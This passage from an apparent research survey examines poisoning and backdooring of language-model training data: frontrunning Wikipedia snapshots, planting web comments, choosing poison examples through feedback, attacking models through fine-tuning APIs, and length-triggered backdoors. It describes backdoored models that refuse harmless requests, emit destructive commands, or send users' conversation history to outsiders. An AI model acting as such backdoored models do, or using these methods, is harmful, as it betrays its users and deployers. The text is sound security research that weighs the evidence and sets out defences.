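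The other weakness concerns Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of the site, which its operators make twice a month. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever a page contains when it is copied. Because the copying follows a regular public schedule, Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker who edited articles just before they were copied, which they call frontrunning, could poison 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They calculated these figures from records of past snapshots and corrections, without making any edits themselves. They concede that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on a large scale.

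### The fixes and their cost

Dataset makers can provide a simple defense against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Users then discard every downloaded image whose hash doesn't match the published one. Six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, and the most popular download tool can now check them.

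Hash checks also reject images that have changed for harmless reasons, since websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million to keep out a few poisoned ones. The makers of LAION-400M made the check optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

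For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until trusted moderators had removed malicious edits. Vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average, so copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them, if the attacker does not keep restoring the edits.

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with partners in four countries, recommends these fixes. They do not work for Common Crawl, the public web archive where developers get much of their pretraining text, because it has no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page with. For such data, the NSA suggests trusting only content that appears on many websites. It advises organizations that cannot check crawled data not to use it for now.

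### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues study how an attacker could get poisoned text into the rest of the corpus through the comment sections of ordinary websites. The attacker has no access to the model or its training data and does not know which pages a crawler will fetch, but can post comments like any other visitor and run filtering tools that developers have published.

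Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that an attempt to comment on a randomly chosen page gets text into the corpus:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page survives filtering)

Each factor after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. For the first factor, they examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with short texts of their own, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the tools used for Dolma 3. The extraction program kept 71.9% of the inserted texts. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed a set of simple rules, 40.4% of those passed a test for English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality classifier:

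0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the corpus, which was enough for a gibberish backdoor, the attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages (250 / 0.00134), only about 6,300 of which would have a comment section. The paper estimates between 100,000 and one million pages and describes this as feasible with automated posting.

The higher end of that range is more realistic, because the 3.4% figure includes all pages that display comments, and many of these do not accept comments from strangers. In another sample in the paper, only 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. If that share applied here, the attacker would have to try about 820,000 pages. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that a saved copy does not reveal. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on websites they had set up themselves.

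Comments also have only about 50 tokens each, compared with 1,680 for the documents behind the figure of 250. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker needs about 34 times as many comments and would have to try more than six million pages.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3. But an attacker could poison that much only by commenting on every page that has a comment section, which would take roughly 68 million comments for a single crawl of about two billion pages.

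### Advertisements and rewritten text

Anyone can pay to place advertising text on thousands of websites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. Almost 93% of the slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do. When the researchers visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text the crawler could not read, and none of the readable text came from advertisers. An attacker who did not know how crawlers work could therefore spend heavily on advertisements without adding any text to the corpus.

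Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In a test of this step, gibberish survived in about 1% of poisoned documents, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%. Rewriting can therefore hinder some attackers much more than others, depending on their goals.

### What the comments did to models

To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues pretrained five sizes of model on Dolma 3 text mixed with short passages favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tested how often each model preferred the favoured name, before and after fine-tuning on clean conversations. At a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, the results were as follows:

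| Parameters | Clean model, before fine-tuning | Poisoned model, before fine-tuning | Clean model, after fine-tuning | Poisoned model, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

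Before fine-tuning, the poison worked about equally well at every model size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining differences of one to three points could be chance, since there were only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of names. In the 2024 pretraining study, a similar shift persisted through post-training even in larger models, so whether the effect fades may depend on how the models are trained.

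The researchers added poison in fixed amounts rather than the amounts their estimate predicts. Even at the lowest rate they tested, 0.001%, the largest model trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. By their estimate, an attacker would have to try posting on almost eight million pages to place that many comments. The study shows that comments can reach a corpus and that comment-like text can influence a model, but not that an attacker could do both with a realistic number of comments.

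### Text planted on the real web

Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison them. They found one domain whose owner and images had both changed, but it belonged to a domain trader who was showing advertisements.

Opponents of AI have provided a clearer case. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Some, called tarpits, trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. Another, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate errors for models to learn. In the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026, the study found 564 different documents from three such sources, 14 of them from Poison Fountain.

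They also found one tarpit page in FineWeb, a published pretraining corpus, when they searched the parts built from two crawls that contained 36 pages from that tarpit. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of such pages, which predicts that about one of the 36 would remain. This check is useful because the comment study had no released corpus to search for its simulated comments.

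The total of 564 is more than 250, but these documents share no trigger or behavior, and filtering would remove most of them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on them, so their effect is unknown.

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) considers the network almost certainly intended to influence language models. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

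DFRLab concludes that training data have already been compromised, but for Pravda it shows only that the articles are in Common Crawl's archive. It looked for memorized text in Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. The model did not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages before that date. Models memorize only some of their training data, so this does not prove that the articles were missing from it. The websites of Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, load their articles by script, so they failed for the same reason as the advertisements. The archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text.

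Reports about the Russian disinformation network Pravda often confuse training data with pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) cites a finding by the monitoring company NewsGuard that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of responses. Despite Meduza's headline, NewsGuard itself refers to retrieved data, so the figure is not evidence of poisoned training.

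Text that nobody planted for models may matter more than planted text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in the open corpus CulturaX matched material coordinated by the Chinese state. That is 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese documents, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. The state produced this material for human readers and needed no knowledge of the pipeline for it to enter the corpus.

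### Open pipelines and the argument for secrecy

Graf and colleagues could estimate the survival of poisoned text only because the Dolma 3 filters were public, and an attacker can practise on the same filters. This is again a reason for secrecy. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces entries from the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, lists limiting the release of datasets as a defence, because doing so makes models trained on similar data harder to target.

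An attacker would want to know which pipeline a developer uses, because the share of poisoned text that survives depends on it. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's text through reconstructions of three published pipelines, 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it survived. The 5.5% measured for comments therefore applies only to Dolma 3's filters. If a developer keeps the pipeline secret, the attacker can't tell whether almost all of the poison will be removed or half of it will survive.

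Access to the filters may help an attacker less than expected. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, using feedback from the published filters, but the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. This is likely because the filters evaluate the whole page, and a comment is only a small part of it.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find poisoned text. Researchers found the tarpit page in FineWeb and the state material in CulturaX because both corpora are open. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* points out that commercial developers do not disclose their corpora, so outsiders cannot search them in the same way. Carlini and colleagues argue for more transparency, including public records of what each dataset contains. The NSA takes a middle position, asking developers to attest to their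 filtering methods and provide evidence that these work.

Kerckhoffs's principle helps identify which secrets are worth keeping. Hashes protect a dataset even if the attacker knows everything about it. The random order of a Wikipedia snapshot must stay secret, but only until the copying is finished, and the next snapshot gets a new order. The order is therefore more like a cryptographic key than anything in the spam filter was. A secret filter must stay secret for as long as the developer uses it. If it checks only the form of a text, as the filters in the anti-AI study did, it will miss well-written falsehoods even if the attacker has never seen it.

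### Whether pipeline knowledge belongs under k.i

In the 2014 list, Biggio and colleagues describe item k.i simply as "the training data". Knowledge of the pipeline could count as partial knowledge of those data, since it concerns where they come from, when someone collects them and which of them remain. The three attackers know very different things, however:

| Attacker | Content of the other training data | Sources | Time of collection | Filters |
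|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys expired domains | Captions, which are on the public list | Every address | Not needed | Not considered |
| Edits Wikipedia | Public, but not needed | Wikipedia | To within about 30 minutes | Not considered |
| Posts comments | Unknown | No particular page | Unknown | Can run published tools |

Item k.i, knowledge of the training data, fits the buyer of expired domains fairly well, because the public list is part of the dataset. It does not fit the Wikipedia editor, who could know every word of the last snapshot and still fail to get an edit into the next one. The commenter knows none of the corpus but can estimate the chance that a comment will be included in it.

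The two kinds of knowledge also answer different questions. In the two-level problem, the victim trains on D_tr ∪ D_p, the clean data and the poison. On the web, the victim trains on

D_tr ∪ P(D_p)

where D_p is now the text that the attacker publishes and P(D_p) is whatever the pipeline keeps of it. Knowing D_tr helps an attacker predict what the poison will do to the model. Knowing P helps them predict whether the model will see the poison at all. An attacker planting a backdoor needs little of the first kind of knowledge but cannot do without some of the second, so pipeline knowledge deserves an item of its own.

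It also changes how to state the attacker's capability. Item c.iii is the number of training samples the attacker controls, but on the web the attacker decides only how many to publish. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, an attacker who expected 250 documents to survive would usually get between about 220 and 280. In practice the attempts go through the same pipeline, so they can fail together. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before the other filters run, which would reduce the number to almost zero, however many comments the attacker had posted. An evaluation should therefore state how much text the attacker publishes and what they know about the pipeline, and measure how much of that text survives.

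## What knowledge and feedback still add to language model poisoning

Some backdoors in language models work even when the attacker knows almost nothing about the model, but the pretraining studies did not show what an attacker would gain by knowing more. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fine-tuning tasks to compare attackers with different information.

### The choice of examples

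In these experiments, the attacker has already decided on a trigger, a behavior and how many examples to poison, and only has to choose which requests to use from a pool of 800 or 900 that could carry the trigger. In most evaluations this choice is random, on the assumption that one choice is about as good as another.

Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot, on three tasks, in which a trigger was meant to make it refuse a harmless request, output a destructive computer command instead of an answer, or agree to a harmful request. The small version of each task used two to five poisoned examples and 100 or 200 clean ones. The full version used five to nine poisoned examples and about 1,000 clean ones, with twice as many passes through the data. The researchers measured success on triggered requests they had not used in training or in choosing examples.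 With the model, clean data, trigger and poison count fixed, success ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on which poisoned examples the attacker used.

Those figures are the extremes across three tasks, but the spread within a single task could be just as wide. On the refusal task, 82% of randomly chosen sets never made the model refuse, while the best set from one search made it refuse 78% of requests.

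The researchers had made the choice of poison examples matter by using, for each task, the smallest number that had any noticeable effect. In the full version, one way of choosing examples failed completely with four or fewer, and its success then rose steeply. Near such a threshold, a slightly better set of examples can make a failing attack succeed.

Choosing which examples to poison made less difference in image backdoor attacks that used far more poison. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned hundreds of images or more in CIFAR-10, and choosing them carefully raised the success rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points over choosing at random. An attacker could instead choose carefully to match the success rate of random choice with 25% to 53% fewer poisoned images.

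### Gradients and feedback at equal budgets

A pool of 900 examples contains about 27 billion possible sets of four. Testing one set means fine-tuning the model on it and measuring the result, which took about three minutes on one processor in the small version. Muhamed and colleagues therefore limited each method to 1,500 tests.

The first attacker tests 1,500 random sets. Another has the model's parameters and uses its gradients and internal representations to estimate how much each example would help, then tests the 1,500 sets with the highest totals. A third has no access to the parameters and uses the results of earlier tests to decide which sets to test next. All three keep whichever set did best on a separate group of validation requests. The table gives the success rates in the small version, with two rows for comparison:

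| Method | Refusal | Destructive command | Harmful request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, average set | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Gradients, best of 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| Random choice, best of 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Gradients, best of 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Feedback only, 1,500 tests | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

When each attacker had 1,500 tests, the one with gradients did no better on average than the one who chose at random. Gradients helped on the refusal task but hurt on the other two. The attacker guided only by feedback did best on all three.

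The last row slightly overstates the feedback method's results, because it uses the most successful version for each task. A single version used for every task averaged about 72%, still well ahead of the other two attackers.

Gradients were most useful to an attacker who could run only a few tests. On SmolLM-360M, a much smaller model, the gradient method reached 36% after ten tests, before the feedback method had enough results to learn from. Random search passed that figure within 100 tests but levelled off at about 45%. The feedback method reached 68% after about 370 tests, while the gradient method reached only 54% after 1,500.

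The advantage of feedback over random search also varied with the task. For a model trained to translate requests into computer commands, the attack reached 67% with feedback and 47% with random choice after 1,200 tests. For a shopping agent meant to buy one particular expensive product, it reached 91% and 84% after 750 tests. At least half of the random sets had no effect on the shopping agent, but random search still did well because a few sets were very strong and 750 tries were enough to find one.

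### Why the gradients were poor guides

The gradient method scores each example separately and adds up the scores. But the success of a set S also depends on how its examples combine:

success(S) = c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + …

Here c is the success rate without poison, aᵢ is what example i contributes alone, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect, positive or negative, of including examples i and j together. The dots stand for combinations of three or more. Suppose two similar examples each add 20 points alone but only 22 together, so b is −18. Two dissimilar examples that each add 10 points alone could add 40 together, with a b of +20. A method that uses only the a terms picks the first pair, even though the second adds more.

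Combining examples had effects of this size on the refusal task. Four copies of the best single example had a success rate of zero. The four examples that did best individually reached 49% together, while a set that the researchers built one example at a time, testing every possible addition, reached 76%. That set had a success rate of zero with two examples and 33% with three.

The gradient scores were often wrong about individual examples too. On the harmful-request task, their ranking correlated at −0.17 with the examples' measured strength, so the attacker would have done slightly better by reversing it. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the scores miss much of what happens in fine-tuning because they describe the model at one moment, while training goes through the data many times. The linear approximation behind Demontis and colleagues' transfer measures has a similar weakness when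 changes are large.

The researchers tried between 14 and 19 scoring methods per task, but not the metagradients of Engstrom and colleagues, which take an entire training run into account. The comparison therefore shows only that these approximations gain little from the parameters, and a better white-box method might gain more. As with some of the surrogate attacks on digits, testing with full access to the weights did not produce the strongest attack, although an attacker with the parameters could also have used the feedback method.

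### Feedback in the 2014 list

Feedback (k.v in the 2014 list) helped attackers more here than knowing the parameters (k.iv). An attacker with the parameters and ten tests averaged 40%, while one with 1,500 tests and no parameters averaged 77%. When both had 1,500 tests, the attacker without the parameters was still 21 points ahead.

However, this feedback differs from the kind the list describes. Biggio and colleagues' example, labels, comes from a finished model, which helps an evader who will attack that same model. A poisoner who queries the current model learns little about how poison will affect the next one. In *Pick Your Poison*, the attacker sees, 1,500 times, the result of training on the poison.

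Such feedback also overlaps with the other items, because an attacker who has the starting parameters, the clean data and the training method needs only computing time to run all the tests themselves. Feedback is a separate item only when someone else runs the training.

The list omits the number of tests, although changing that number changed the gradient method's average from 40% to 56%. Muhamed and colleagues argue that claims about a system's vulnerability mean little without details of how many tests the attacker could run and how hard the attacker searched.

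Testing with random poison understates the worst case. A designer who tried a few random sets on these tasks would expect attacks to succeed about a quarter of the time, but a better choice of the same number of examples succeeds three quarters of the time. A search that used about 4,500 tests reached 97% on the command task, so 77% is not the worst case either. In pretraining, Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents, but they did not search for the strongest possible ones, so a well-informed attacker might need fewer.

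### A model behind an API

An attacker can get this kind of feedback without having a copy of the model. Some companies offer fine-tuning through an API, an interface through which customers submit training data and then test the resulting model. Muhamed and colleagues used such a service to attack Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, on the refusal task. They could not see its parameters or gradients, so they could not use the gradient methods.

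With two poisoned examples among 202 and a budget of 200 tests, the feedback method reached 72%. Random sets averaged 16%, and the best of 200 random sets reached 46%. The 72% is somewhat optimistic because it is the highest of ten final candidates, chosen and scored on the same test requests. Results also varied by about 7 points between training runs. Neither problem is large enough to explain the lead over random choice.

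So withholding this model's weights would not have stopped the attack. A fine-tuning provider could limit the number of runs or look for customers who submit hundreds of nearly identical datasets, although the study tested neither measure.

### Models the attacker has not tested

If the attacker does not know which model the victim will fine-tune, the poison has to transfer between models. The researchers took ten poison sets chosen with feedback from Llama-3-8B and ten random sets, and used them unchanged on nine other models, five from the Llama family and four from other families. For each model, they compared the best set from each group by how probable it made the response the attacker wanted. The best chosen set outperformed the best random set on six of the nine models for the refusal task, six for harmful requests and four for the destructive command.

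This is weak evidence of transfer. Coin tosses would produce 16 or more wins out of 27 about 22% of the time. The comparison also lets the attacker pick the best of ten sets for each model, which again requires feedback from that model. Some differences were large, in both directions. On Mistral-7B, the best random set for the command task worked almost perfectly and was far stronger than the best chosen one.

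Gradients gave no visible advantage even on the model they came from. In another test, Muhamed and colleagues computed gradient scores on each of ten models, then tried the set chosen using each model's scores on all ten. In 30 comparisons, a model's own gradients never produced the best set for it, though about three successes would be expected by chance. They conclude that gradient scores are specific to a model and do not transfer. The result could equally mean that the scores were poor guides on every model, including the one they came from.

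### Sensitivity to clean data and training

Doubling the clean data reduced the success of the chosen sets to zero on all three tasks. This appears to contradict the finding that the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs hardly grows with the dataset.

The training procedure probably explains the difference. Muhamed and colleagues mostly used full-batch training, in which every step processes the whole dataset, so that the same poison would always give the same result. On the refusal task, four poisoned examples made up 2% of the data in every step, and 1% after the clean data doubled. Developers normally train on small batches, and one poisoned example in a batch of 32 makes up about 3% of it, however much clean data the full dataset contains.

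When the researchers repeated the test with batches of 32, the attack remained partly effective after the clean data was doubled. It reached 71% in one run, though results varied widely between runs. A designer who had tested only full-batch training would have wrongly concluded that adding clean data was an adequate defence. The sets chosen with feedback were still stronger on average than those chosen with gradients, even though the attacker had chosen both under full-batch training.

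The main experiments also differ from real attacks in other ways. They cover only fine-tuning, which for the three main tasks changed only a small set of added weights. The victim used no defence against poisoning, and the attacker did not try to hide the poison from a filter or a human reader. It is unknown whether careful choice would matter as much among hundreds of pretraining documents. With that many, strong and weak documents might average out, as the smaller gains in the image experiments suggest.

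### Whether an outsider could get this feedback

Limited knowledge is a bigger obstacle than cost to poisoning a model during fine-tuning. One search with 1,500 tests took about 76 hours on a single processor, which Muhamed and colleagues price at $75 to $150. But each test used the victim's own base model, clean data and training settings, and an outsider has to guess some of these.

The base model may be easy to guess, since many developers start from a public one. The clean data are harder to obtain, unless the victim fine-tunes on a public dataset. An attacker who published that dataset, with a few poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones, already has all of it. An outsider who contributes a few examples to a company's private collection does not already have the rest of the data.

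Tests on an imperfect copy can still help. Muhamed and colleagues let the attacker practise on the small version of each task and then run about ten tests on the full version. Success averaged 69%, compared with 52% for a random search using the same amount of computing. But both versions used the same base model and similar data, so this attacker guessed most of the victim's set-up correctly.

Findings on image backdoors differ on how closely the practice runs must match the victim's training setup. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, an attacker who did not know the victim's network design or training settings could still use 9% to 59% fewer poisoned images. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, argue that examples chosen through practice runs become less effective when the settings differ, and propose a method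 that needs no such runs. Xia and all three coauthors also worked on this later paper. In both papers, the attacker can examine the clean training images, which few outsiders could do.

The form of the feedback matters too. In the three main tasks, the attacker learned how probable the response they wanted had become, so they could tell a set that nearly worked from one that had no effect. An attacker who sees only a chatbot's answers learns much less. On the refusal task, four out of five random sets would have looked equally useless to them.

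Repeated feedback of this kind is hardly plausible for pretraining because each run costs so much. An attacker who posts text for a future crawl would get at most one result per released model, long after posting, and could not tell which documents caused it. The attacker could test documents on small models first, but nobody has shown that documents chosen this way work better on a large one.

Information about the data pipeline is easier to get, at least for open models, though *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* leaves open how much an attacker could gain from it. The paper adds that an attacker might target models for languages with little text on the web, where the same effort would poison a larger share of the corpus. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, this advantage may be smaller than it looks. *Automated Subtle Emergent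 Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model allowed to practise against a data screen eventually wrote training data that passed the screen and still made a small research model misaligned.

### Triggers that depend on the tokenizer

Knowledge can also determine which triggers an attacker can use. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors triggered by the length of the input rather than its content. Language models encode each token's position because word order affects meaning, so a model can learn to behave differently when an input is long. The attacker adds examples to the fine-tuning data and does not need the model's parameters.

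A model measures length in tokens, and the count depends on the tokenizer and on the markers that the developer's prompt format adds. Suppose an attacker using the wrong tokenizer counts 100 tokens where the model receives 108. A backdoor designed to respond only to exactly 100 tokens will miss that input, but one that responds to anything above 80 will still work. Wen and colleagues therefore consider threshold triggers the realistic choice for an attacker who is unsure of the tokenizer, and reserve exact triggers for one who knows both the tokenizer and the prompt format.

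With the right tokenizer, both kinds succeeded more than 96% of the time on every model tested. The extra knowledge gave the attacker control over when the backdoor would respond. The study did not test an attacker with the wrong tokenizer, so the tolerance of threshold triggers to that error is inferred from their behavior near the threshold. In one experiment, the success rate rose gradually from 15% four tokens below the threshold to 100% three tokens above it.

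Clean data also disrupted exact triggers more than threshold triggers. When the researchers added 100 clean examples that met the length condition but had correct answers, success fell to 78% for the exact trigger and 95% for the threshold. In practice, few clean examples would have one exact length, while many would exceed a threshold.

The looser trigger also helps an attacker with little access because ordinary use can set it off. Wen and colleagues simulated conversations with a model trained to send the conversation history to an outsider once the exchange grew long. The model produced a correct message of this kind in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and in 75% of trials above 700. As with the agent backdoor that responded to a string already on the victim's computer, the attacker doesn't need to be present when the model is in use.
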